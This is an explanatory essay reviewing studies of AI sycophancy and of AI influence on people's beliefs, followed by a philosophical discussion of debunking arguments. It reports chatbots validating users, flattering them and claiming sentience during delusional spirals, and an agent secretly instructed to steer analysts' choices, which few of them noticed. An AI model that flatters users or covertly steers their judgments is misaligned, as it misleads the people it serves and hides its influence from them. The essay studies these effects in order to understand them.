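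The puzzle is also designed so that examples that fit a wrong guess can never show that it is wrong. For many real questions, such examples can reveal the mistake, but Ruth's question may be like the puzzle. Every success on today's models fits both the claim that her technique works at any size and the claim that it stops working just above the sizes anyone has tried. An assistant could keep listing true successes without helping her choose between the two.

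### Political views and private quarrels

A number puzzle means little to the people who play it. Two other groups of researchers studied beliefs that people care about.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to question them, while a fourth group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one did the opposite.

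The study had no group without AI, but the group that chatted about pets is almost as good a comparison, because such a chat is unlikely to change anyone's view of gun control. The larger problem is that the effects came from chatbots with special instructions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study, ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes. Ruth has no reason to think anyone instructed her assistant to validate her.

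To separate two things a validating chatbot does, the third experiment had some chatbots give one-sided facts and others only agree or disagree. The one-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number game, where the choice of examples misled people. If Ruth turned off her assistant's compliments, she might be misled just as much, though she might enjoy using it less.

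*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines quarrels, starting with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided against the writer of every post, but 11 models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict, and the effects were larger. People trusted a reply less when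 the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

All of these comparisons are between a model that takes the user's side and one that takes the other side. None includes a group that used a neutral model or no model at all, so the disapproving model might have caused much of the difference by talking people out of their first view. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement. Ruth could easily do the same if she asks for help with a research plan that assumes her technique works, and the assistant improves the plan without commenting on that assumption.

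Naveed and Fain's 200 participants discussed content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics. They changed their opinions at about the same rate whether the model was ordinary, flattering or told to put accuracy first. But people who talked to the accuracy-first model were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. The study had no group without AI, so the ordinary model may have added nothing to people's confidence and only failed to reduce it where a franker adviser would have.

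### Delusions and false discoveries

Much of the public worry about sycophancy comes from cases in which people lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages.

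Some of these users believed they had made a discovery. One talked with a chatbot about the drug DMT, misdiagnosed mental illness, and "novel discoveries in math and physics". This user later tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another kept pasting a ritual message into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. The chatbot replied that the message had produced "emergent behavior" and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The only evidence for this supposed finding about AI was the chatbot's own replies.

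A researcher might recognise a milder form of this. Someone proposes an idea, the assistant develops and praises it, and the longer version feels better supported than the original, although nobody has tested either. Batista and Griffiths note that people often leave long chats feeling they have discovered something.

These logs are nevertheless a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group and some through journalists, and then left out logs with no sign of delusion. Because every remaining log showed some sign of delusion, we cannot use them to estimate how often delusion occurs. We also cannot conclude that agreement caused it, because the sample included no ordinary users for comparison. Someone planning a holiday might also find signs of sycophancy in most replies, since all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann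 tested lean towards the user. Some of the users may also have been ill before they started using a chatbot.

These cases don't show that a month of heavy use has probably deluded Ruth. But even without a dramatic delusion, she could still have become somewhat too sure of a reasonable claim. The logs contain no evidence about this milder error.

### When agreeable advice brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the largest test of how agreeable advice affects people's decisions, and the result went against the usual fear. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 decisions taken from earlier economics research, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market, or choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Some decisions had a correct answer, and others were matters of taste or conscience.

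For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide at once, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk first to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The opening message to the chatbot included the participant's leaning, unless the participant edited it out. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

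The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. If people had added up what they heard, those who leaned opposite ways should have ended further apart than people who had no conversation.

Without a chat, the two sides' final choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth, and each side moved about equally far towards the other. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest sign of widening was in a task where people decided how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and even that could have been chance.

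Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the chatbot's effect, assuming it was sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% expected it to push people apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the danger seem greater. But the experts had read descriptions of all 30 tasks, so the result can't be explained by the study choosing decisions where everyone would have thought AI harmless.

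The chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with a correct answer. Someone who shared the experts' fears and refused to discuss such decisions with an AI would have missed this small gain. They would have been right about how chatbots behave but over-corrected for it.

Sycophancy still nearly eliminated the narrowing. The chatbot instructed to build confidence gave supporting arguments 77% of the time, and the narrowing with it was only 0.03 standard deviations. Even this version did not move people further apart than no chat did.

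### Allowing for the usual slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain these results with a simple model in which users expect a chatbot to be agreeable. Two people start with different opinions, and each consults an AI that has some information about the best answer but tilts what it tells them towards their own side. If both know how large the tilt usually is, they can subtract it. They are then left with the same information about the best answer, so both move towards that answer and therefore towards each other.

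Suppose that on an evenly balanced question, an assistant usually gives five arguments for the user's side and three against, which is close to the ratio in the experiment. An experienced user who hears five for and three against will think the question is balanced. If she hears four of each, she will take it as a sign that she was wrong. If she hears seven for and one against, she will become more confident, whether the evidence favours her view or the assistant is just more sycophantic than the ones she is used to.

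This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot did worse, since its users had no reason to expect so much agreement. The model also implies that people who underestimate sycophancy will benefit less from advice. Consistent with this, participants who used AI less than once a week converged less than regular users, although the two groups may differ in many other ways.

The researchers looked for other explanations and found little support for them. People who chatted for longer did not converge more, so extra time to think was probably not the cause. Opposing arguments might have counted for more than supporting ones if people found them more novel, but they did not seem to. Criticism also did not seem to work better when more agreement came with it. These were exploratory comparisons between conversations that differed in many ways, and nobody asked participants how much agreement they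 expected, so the evidence that choices converged is stronger than the evidence for why they did.

Other findings suggest that people don't knowingly correct for the slant. Rathje and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the affirming model "objective", "fair" or "honest". People may adjust without being aware of it, much as they learn to expect little criticism from a kind friend, but then they would also struggle to notice when they had adjusted too little.

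### How far the studies conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Only Conlon and Schwardmann had people decide without AI, and compared with those decisions, ordinary, agreeable advice was useful on average. The nearest equivalent in the other studies is the group that chatted about pets, and compared with that group, the ordinary chatbot did not change political attitudes. The number game and quarrel experiments compared one kind of AI with another. They suggest that a less agreeable assistant would leave people less sure of themselves, which could be true even if both assistants were better than none.

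The studies also differ in how one-sided the AI was. In the number game, the confirming AI offered only sequences that fitted the participant's guess, while the ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment raised about three opposing arguments for every five supporting ones. A linear extrapolation from that experiment's two chatbots suggests that users who lean opposite ways would start to move apart once about 80% of the arguments favoured their own side. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two data points.

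Confidence can also change independently of choice. In the decision experiment, people became more confident that they had chosen well after talking to the ordinary chatbot, even on matters of taste, where nobody could check whether they had. But they did not become more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. The conversation seems to have made them surer of whatever they chose in the end. In the quarrels, people rated whether they had been right all along, and an affirming model is more likely to raise that kind of confidence.

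Confidence can rise without accuracy even when the AI isn't being agreeable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked for about a minute with an assistant that argued for an answer, which was sometimes false. On questions where they had started out unsure, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of their answers that were correct went from 50% to 47%. So Ruth's feeling that she has settled her question is weak evidence that she has, whether the AI agreed with her or persuaded her.

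The user in Batista and Griffiths' proof knows nothing about the slant, while the user in Conlon and Schwardmann's model knows its exact size. Real people are presumably in between, and Ruth may have learned roughly how agreeable her assistant is by using it daily. But she probably learned that from emails and code, and the slant varies by task. It may also have grown without her noticing, since stored information about a user can make a model more agreeable.

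The decision experiment differs most from Ruth's month in that its participants met each problem a few minutes before deciding and had little reason to defend their first leaning. Ruth returned to the same question most days, and each time she may have stated her view a little more firmly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed users of sycophantic AI for three weeks, but they studied close relationships, not confidence in a claim. We don't yet know whether people keep allowing for the slant over a month of conversations about one belief.

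Ruth remembers five strong arguments in favour of her technique and none against. If she remembers correctly, her assistant was far more one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment. Either the evidence favours the technique or the assistant followed her hunch more closely than usual, and the conversations would look much the same to her in both cases.

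## Why experts do not notice the influence

Ruth might reply that she is a specialist and would have noticed if her assistant were steering her. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who took this view of the AI feedback on her grant proposals. She told Requarth that her mind was active and she didn't feel beholden to the comments, so she wasn't worried.

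The best test of this kind of confidence is a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. A coin flip decided which choice the professional analysts' AI agent would favour. The analysts usually made that choice, and few mentioned the agent when they explained why.

### Four decisions and a coin

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports on 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. All of them used Python or R, programming languages for data analysis, and had passed a knowledge test, according to 新智元's detailed Chinese account of the trial, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). About 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But calling the whole group "experts" slightly overstates their experience, since just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, as the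 German technology site KIberblick notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Each analyst received data on a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or stop it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth keeping. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition and make three other decisions. The table shows the options for each decision and how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

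| Decision | One option | The other option | Chose the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally | By how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare them | Change over time in farms that joined, against change in farms that did not | Difference between the two groups, adjusted for their other characteristics | 82% |
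| Whom the answer covers | Farms that joined | All members | 81% |

A competent analyst could defend either option in every row. Each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip set whether it would favour extending the service or stopping it. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the favoured option as its own view, bring it up at the right moment and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

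When a coin flip determines the agent's side, agreement well above 50% has to come from the agent's influence on the expert. With an ordinary agent, the two may agree because both are right.

### How often the analysts followed

Across the four decisions, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main measure was the difference between how often people chose an option when their agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. That difference was about

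86% − 14% = 72 percentage points,

with a margin of error from 60 to 83. In other words, on about 72% of decisions, the analyst would have chosen either option depending on what the agent said. On the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin happened to match it half the time, which brings the total back to 86%. (This assumes that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent.)

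The analyst often had no opinion for the agent to overturn. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side on 77% of decisions, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases, however, the analyst had already expressed a preference. In those cases, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

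One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before using the agent. The agent wrote the code and then argued for changing two decisions in the plan. According to 新智元, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points. A difference that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the agent had no influence, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial was too small to tell a moderate effect from none. By this stage most analysts had an estimate above or below the board's threshold, which left them little to decide.

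The agent had already influenced that estimate, though. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers predicted each recommendation to extend or stop the service from the first four coin flips alone. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore have ignored the agent's advice about what to recommend and still reached the conclusion that those four flips made likely.

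### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in a survey why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Six people guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, but none suspected that the agent's views came from a coin toss (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

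The 15% figure is less damning than it seems, because the analysts were asked for reasons, and "the agent suggested it" is not a reason why yield per hectare is a good measure. Someone explaining why a theorem is true doesn't usually mention who taught it to them. The analysts left the agent out, but they had no occasion to deny its influence when answering this question. Their sense of ownership may also have been roughly right, because it concerned the recommendation, and the agent's direct effect on that was uncertain.

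The analysts' confidence is more worrying. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (I would stake my professional reputation on it), those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who went against it at least once averaged 73. Both averages look too high, because a different set of defensible choices would often have reversed the recommendation.

Analysts working alone would have made some arbitrary choices too. As Lasser (2026) points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, scientists have long known that such choices strongly affect a study's results. But fifty analysts working alone would make different choices, and anyone who compared their reports would see them disagree. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any views, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Fifty analysts who followed that agent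 would mostly agree, as Ruth's five colleagues might if they had all asked the same assistant.

### How far the trial applies

The trial is closer to Ruth's situation than most persuasion experiments are, because its participants had professional training in the kind of decision they faced. However, they had no special knowledge of farming. A real farmer might have had firm views on whether to measure yield by land or by cost, and Wright suggests that such a person would have been less willing to follow the agent. Ruth knows her own field well, so she would probably follow less often than these analysts did. But she might be as easily led on a side issue, such as how to count crashed runs.

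Lasser suspects that people are easier to influence when they care less about a task and when the suggestion doesn't conflict with their biases. An invented cooperative is a low-stakes subject with little political content. Caring about her question might make Ruth more careful, but it also gives her a hunch for the assistant to agree with.

The agent in the trial also had instructions to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. An ordinary agent has stable preferences, as the 91% figure shows, but it may argue for them less forcefully or mention the alternatives more often.

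The researchers filed their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. This hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is too large to result from choosing a favorable analysis, but it is one more reason to be cautious about the borderline result on recommendations.

They also left out 11 of the 61 people they had recruited, because those 11 had chosen not to use the agent. Someone who never opens the agent can't be swayed by it, so counting them would have reduced the effect to roughly

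72 × 50/61 ≈ 59 points.

For a question about heavy users, 72 is the more relevant number.

Refusing the agent's help may also have led to more errors and slower work. Six of the 11 people who worked alone made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Those who worked alone typically took 90 minutes, while the others took 65. People chose whether to use the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. But the gap in errors is wide, and an analyst who avoided the agent to protect her independence could easily have reached a wrong answer on her own.

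Both weightings were defensible, so an analyst with no view on how to weight farms loses nothing by accepting the agent's suggestion. She goes wrong only if she then treats the result as if the other weighting would also have produced it.

### Persuaded, or just going along

Suppose two analysts planned to measure yield per hectare, but switched to yield per dollar after their agents argued for it. The first now thinks yield per dollar is the better measure. The second still slightly prefers yield per hectare, but thinks either will do and would rather get on with the work. Their reports are identical, even though the first analyst was persuaded and the second deferred, going along with the agent's judgment without finding it convincing.

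Herdağdelen and colleagues recorded what people chose, which doesn't show whether the agent persuaded them or they deferred to it. The survey doesn't settle this either, because an analyst would repeat the agent's argument whether she believed it or had no other reason to give when asked. Even "Okay, let use you recomendation", which sounds like deference, might come from a person who had just read a good argument.

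A different experiment could separate the two. Some agents could state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts still followed it 86% of the time, the arguments would have made no difference. Researchers could also give everyone a similar dataset a month later with no agent. The first analyst would choose yield per dollar again, and the second would go back to hectares.

Persuasion changes the opinion about the method that an analyst takes into her next project, while deference leaves that opinion alone but still changes her evidence. The second analyst's report might say that the service raised productivity by 5%, and a year later she may remember the 5% but forget which measure produced it. Similarly, the agent that calculated an 80% success rate for Ruth's technique never persuaded her of anything about crashed runs, because she never thought about them, but the 80% still raised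 her credence.

How Ruth can correct her belief also depends on whether the assistant persuaded her or she deferred to it. If it persuaded her, she can review its reasons and look for what they left out. If she deferred, she has no reasons of her own to review, so her belief is only as good as the assistant's judgment on that kind of choice, unless she finds out what the alternatives would have produced.

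In practice, deference to an AI can turn into persuasion. Tomaino found that not bothering to argue with an AI, which looks like deference, left people more persuaded. An analyst who stops objecting to save time may come to believe the claims she let pass.

The difference between choices and beliefs also helps explain why this trial found a large effect when the eight-week field experiment on basic income found almost none. The field experiment measured attitudes, while the trial measured choices that people had to make within the hour, with the agent's proposal in front of them. An 86% rate of following the proposal is compatible with a much smaller change in beliefs.

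### Earlier evidence on experts

Experts were easy to influence long before AI agents existed. KIberblick compares the trial to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The first number or proposal people hear tends to pull their later judgments towards it.

Requarth recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings and varied the asking price. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price shifted their valuations as much as it shifted those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them. Most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

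An asking price contains some information about what a house is worth, so the agents may have been right to give it some weight. The German legal professionals in another of Requarth's examples had no such justification. They rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the number they rolled influenced the sentence they chose.

The estate agents' experience didn't reduce the influence of the misleading price, and it seems to have given them a better explanation for thinking the price hadn't influenced them. Neither experiment shows that expertise is useless. Estate agents presumably value houses better than students do when they haven't seen a misleading price.

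Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's verdict even against one's own judgment. Researchers can measure the harm it does in tasks that have a right answer. When 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas, the six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have looked less carefully at areas it had not marked. This result is weak evidence against using such software in general, because it concerns only the six best readers and the hardest cases. But it does count against the idea that the most skilled people are least at risk from a machine's advice.

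In the Anthropic trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the trial had only 50 participants, so the researchers could have missed a small or moderate effect. With far more participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that knowing more about a policy only slightly reduced AI's advantage over human persuaders.

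Unlike an asking price or a pair of dice, an AI agent also supplies reasons. The estate agents had to come up with their own justifications for a valuation that the asking price had shifted. The AI agent gave the analysts reasonable justifications that any reviewer would have accepted.

### When AI helps with the writing

Anchoring and automation bias affect judgments about a particular case, but a writing assistant can change a person's opinion on a general question, even when nobody is trying to convince them. Requarth describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which people wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. As they typed, an AI system suggested ways to finish their sentences, and the suggestions favoured one side. The writers' attitudes moved towards that side.

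This is stronger evidence of a change in belief than the Anthropic trial, because the researchers measured attitudes as well as what people wrote. If the writers had accepted the suggestions only to save effort, their essays would have changed but their opinions would not. Their opinions may have changed because putting a view into words made it feel like their own, or because the suggestions drew their attention to some considerations and away from others.

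Most of the writers did not notice the influence, and most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". Warning them beforehand or explaining the bias afterwards made no difference.

A correction did work in the conspiracy experiments, but it rebutted the specific claims that had persuaded people. The writers learned only that the suggestions had favored one side, and got no new facts about the death penalty. Someone who knows a source was biased still has to work out which of her opinions to change and by how much.

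A 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass suggests that knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it. People played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The researchers told some players, explicitly and repeatedly, that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. Those players still rated their performance higher than players who received neutral feedback. Ruth knows that assistants flatter their users, but that knowledge alone may do little to protect her.

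Scientists use writing assistants mostly on subjects they know well, where biased suggestions may have less influence. Requarth points out that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. He worries less about bad suggestions, which experts can usually spot, than about AI changing which problems seem worth thinking about. A researcher could reject every sentence an assistant offers on a research plan and still spend the afternoon on the question it raised.

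### Why people misreport where their views came from

People can remember a conversation accurately and still not know how it influenced them. The agent influenced an analyst's choice if she would have chosen differently had it taken the other side. She had only one session with one agent, so she can't tell from memory what she would have chosen in that case. The researchers could detect the influence only because the coin flip gave them two groups to compare.

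When someone asks an expert to explain her choice, she has to answer from what she knows, which is mostly the arguments for it. If those arguments are good, her explanation will be good and will seem complete. Kahneman, whom Requarth quotes, wrote that confidence depends on "the coherence of the story one has constructed" and not on the quality or amount of the information behind it. An agent that makes an honest and well-organised case for one option gives her the material for a coherent story.

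People also tend to remember a claim for longer than they remember its source. An argument that Ruth read in the first week of the month may seem to her, by the fourth, like something she has always thought. Professional pride may also contribute. An employer pays an analyst for her judgment, so it is uncomfortable for her to write "the agent suggested it and I saw no reason to object", even when that is true and sensible. The trial can't show how much each of these factors contributed to the agent going unmentioned.

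Technical knowledge of AI may not help people notice its influence. In a study that Requarth summarises, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance and less accurate in judging it. They were judging their test scores rather than AI's influence on their opinions, but the result gives AI researchers little reason to think they are an exception.

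### What asking people can establish

Self-report is still useful for some purposes. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so asking people what they chose works reasonably well. Asking for their reasons is also useful if the aim is to test those reasons, because the merit of an argument for weighting farms equally doesn't depend on who thought of it first.

Asking people how much they relied on AI is much less useful. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) draws this lesson from the trial, and it casts doubt on the statements about AI use that journals and employers increasingly request. An analyst may truthfully state that she used Claude Code to write her programs without knowing that it also determined how she defined productivity.

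Ruth can weigh her own testimony by the same calculation as any other evidence. Suppose that 90% of researchers who were not swayed by their assistants would say they reached their own conclusions, and that 80% of those who were swayed would say the same. These numbers are invented, but the example of the estate agents suggests that the second could be high. The likelihood ratio is then 90/80, or about 1.1. If Ruth initially saw a 50% chance that her assistant had not swayed her, her sincere feeling of independence should raise that chance to about 53%.

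An expert's statement that she was influenced would also be hard to interpret. After reading about the trial, Ruth might become convinced that her view about the technique came from her assistant. But she can't know what she would have believed after a month without the assistant any better than the analysts could, so this new conviction is also a guess.

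## Whether a belief's origin is a reason to doubt it

Suppose Ruth guesses right, and her assistant did talk her into near-certainty about the technique. It isn't obvious that this should worry her. Every belief comes from somewhere, and one with an odd origin can still be true. The case for worrying goes like this:

1. I hold this view because of my conversations with a model.
2. If the model had leaned the other way, I would hold the opposite view.
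3. The model's lean does not track the truth.
4. So I should hold the view less firmly.

A debunking argument uses a belief's origin as a reason to doubt it, and philosophers were making such arguments long before chatbots existed. A much-discussed example comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements that are true because of how the world is ("some bachelors are tall"). He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone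 to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should change someone's mind. An irrelevant influence on a belief helped cause it but has no bearing on whether it is true. All our beliefs have some irrelevant influences, so if every one were a reason for doubt, we could believe almost nothing. But some, such as hypnosis, clearly are reasons for doubt. Ruth needs to know whether her assistant's influence is one of these.

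### What "because" covers

*You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with an example in which White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory caused the belief and is also a good reason for it. Ruth's conversations could likewise have caused her belief by giving her good reasons, so it is not yet a criticism to say that they caused it.

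Ruth can be fairly sure that they caused it, since she had no other new evidence that month. Someone who had also run experiments and talked to colleagues would find it harder to tell. So would someone whose model had mainly affected which considerations seemed decisive, a possibility that Guingrich and colleagues raise.

### If the model had leaned the other way

The coin-flip trial is a real example of the second premise, because most of the analysts' choices depended on which side their agent happened to favour. Ruth had only one assistant, so she has to guess what she would think if it had favoured the other side. If it was merely agreeing with her, she should instead imagine starting the month with the opposite hunch.

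Even if the second premise is true, it doesn't show that anything went wrong. If Ruth's thermometer had read 30 degrees this morning instead of 10, she would believe it was warm outside, and that is how a thermometer should affect her beliefs. Her belief's dependence on the reading is a problem only if the reading is unrelated to the temperature.

A belief can also be suspect when the second premise is false. Vavova imagines a dictator who has brainwashed everyone. Even if things could not realistically have gone differently, people would still have reason to doubt what the dictator taught them. Similarly, a popular assistant's lean could be wrong even if the company behind it never considered giving it a different one.

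This example also counts against a proposal by White, which Vavova discusses. White thinks irrelevant influences worry us only because they reveal disagreement, so on his view Cohen was really troubled by all the clever people at Harvard who thought he was wrong. But nobody disagrees with the brainwashed population, and that doesn't make its beliefs any safer. Nor are Ruth's beliefs any safer if all her colleagues agree with her because they use the same assistant.

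### Whether the lean tracks the truth

A model's lean tracks the truth if the model would probably have leaned differently had the truth been different. The likelihood ratio measures this. If Ruth's assistant had favoured 80% of the earlier safety techniques that later worked and 80% of those that later failed, the ratio would be 80/80, or 1, and its favouring her technique would be no evidence that the technique works. If it had favoured only 20% of the failures, the ratio would be 4, and the lean alone should raise her credence from 50% to 80%.

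Sometimes the third premise is false because the model has drawn on more evidence than the user has. Suppose researchers have published forty tests of the technique. Ruth has read six, and her assistant has searched all forty and correctly reports that most succeeded. If it had reported that most failed, she would believe the opposite, so the second premise is true. But it would have reported that only if the results had been different. If she discounts the report because it came from a machine, she also discounts the evidence from the thirty-four tests she hasn't read.

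Elga's *Reflection and disagreement* (2007) describes how to defer to an adviser whose judgment you trust completely. Roughly, you should believe what you expect the adviser would believe if she also had your extra evidence. If Ruth knows of an unpublished test that failed, she should estimate what a good judge would conclude from all forty-one tests rather than simply adopt the assistant's conclusion.

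However, a model can have all the relevant facts and still lean towards whichever side the user favours. Its knowledge is a reason to trust that lean only if the lean comes from the knowledge. The conspiracy experiments suggested that the facts limit what an honest assistant can argue well, though probably less on an open question like Ruth's.

If Ruth's hunches are usually right, an assistant that repeats them will usually be right too, but its agreement gives her no further evidence that they are true. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, discusses two people, Alice and Ben, who have the same evidence. Alice concludes that a claim is true and tells Ben. He can use her opinion to check his own thinking, but she can't count it as further evidence that she is right. Ruth is in Alice's position when an assistant repeats her hunch, because the opinion is her own, but to her it feels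 like hearing someone else's.

The opposite mistake is to treat a biased source as a guide to what is false. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, distinguish between being unreliable (not tracking the truth very well) and being anti-reliable (tending to get things wrong). If an assistant were anti-reliable, Ruth could believe the opposite of what it argued. But an assistant that favours her side regardless of the facts is only unreliable, so discovering this gives her no reason to think that the technique will fail.

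It also gives her no reason to move to 50% unless she started there. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a recent paper on such cases, gives an example. Suppose you are 80% confident that the wall in the next room is red. You go in, it looks red, and you become more confident. Then you learn that, in this light, you do no better than chance at judging whether a wall is red. You should go back to 80%, because learning this doesn't weaken the evidence you had before you looked.

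### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Even if the first three steps are true, the last one is still puzzling. Ruth's five arguments are about the technique, while the fact that an agreeable assistant gave them to her is about her and the assistant. It may seem strange that this fact should change what she thinks about the technique.

Christensen gives two examples of how evidence about a person's reasoning can be a reason to doubt their conclusion. In the first, a hospital doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes a treatment, and then a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness, but the doctor should become less confident and recheck the diagnosis. In the second, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have done for years with equal success. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The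 first friend should now think the two answers are about equally likely.

These people have acquired higher-order evidence, evidence about how well they have reasoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists fatigue, bias and drugs among the sources of such evidence, and notes that some philosophers include irrelevant influences such as a religious upbringing.

Higher-order evidence can matter for one person and not for another. In a third example, Christensen imagines solving an easy logic puzzle and then learning that his coffee contained a drug that makes most people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. He should become much less sure of his answer. A friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking the coffee can keep her answer, even if she knows about the drug.

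Ruth has two kinds of reason for caution after her month with the assistant. First, the assistant probably chose the five arguments because they supported one side, which matters to anyone who reads them, including a colleague who is new to them. Second, the daily agreement may have made Ruth less careful when she judged the arguments. Only this second reason is higher-order evidence, and it is a reason for Ruth to trust her own verdict less, not for her colleague to distrust his.

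### Judging the source without assuming the answer

Ruth might try to settle the matter by rereading the five arguments. They still look sound, so she concludes that the assistant was right and that she was lucky to have it.

Vavova uses an example to show why you can't defend a belief against doubt by relying on the belief itself. You watch a short video in a laboratory, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and find the data so convincing that you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that, for half the participants, the video contained hidden cues that made them misread the data as strong support. They can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reason that you must have been in the other half because pets do help and you believe that they do, since this relies on the judgment that the letter gave you reason to doubt.

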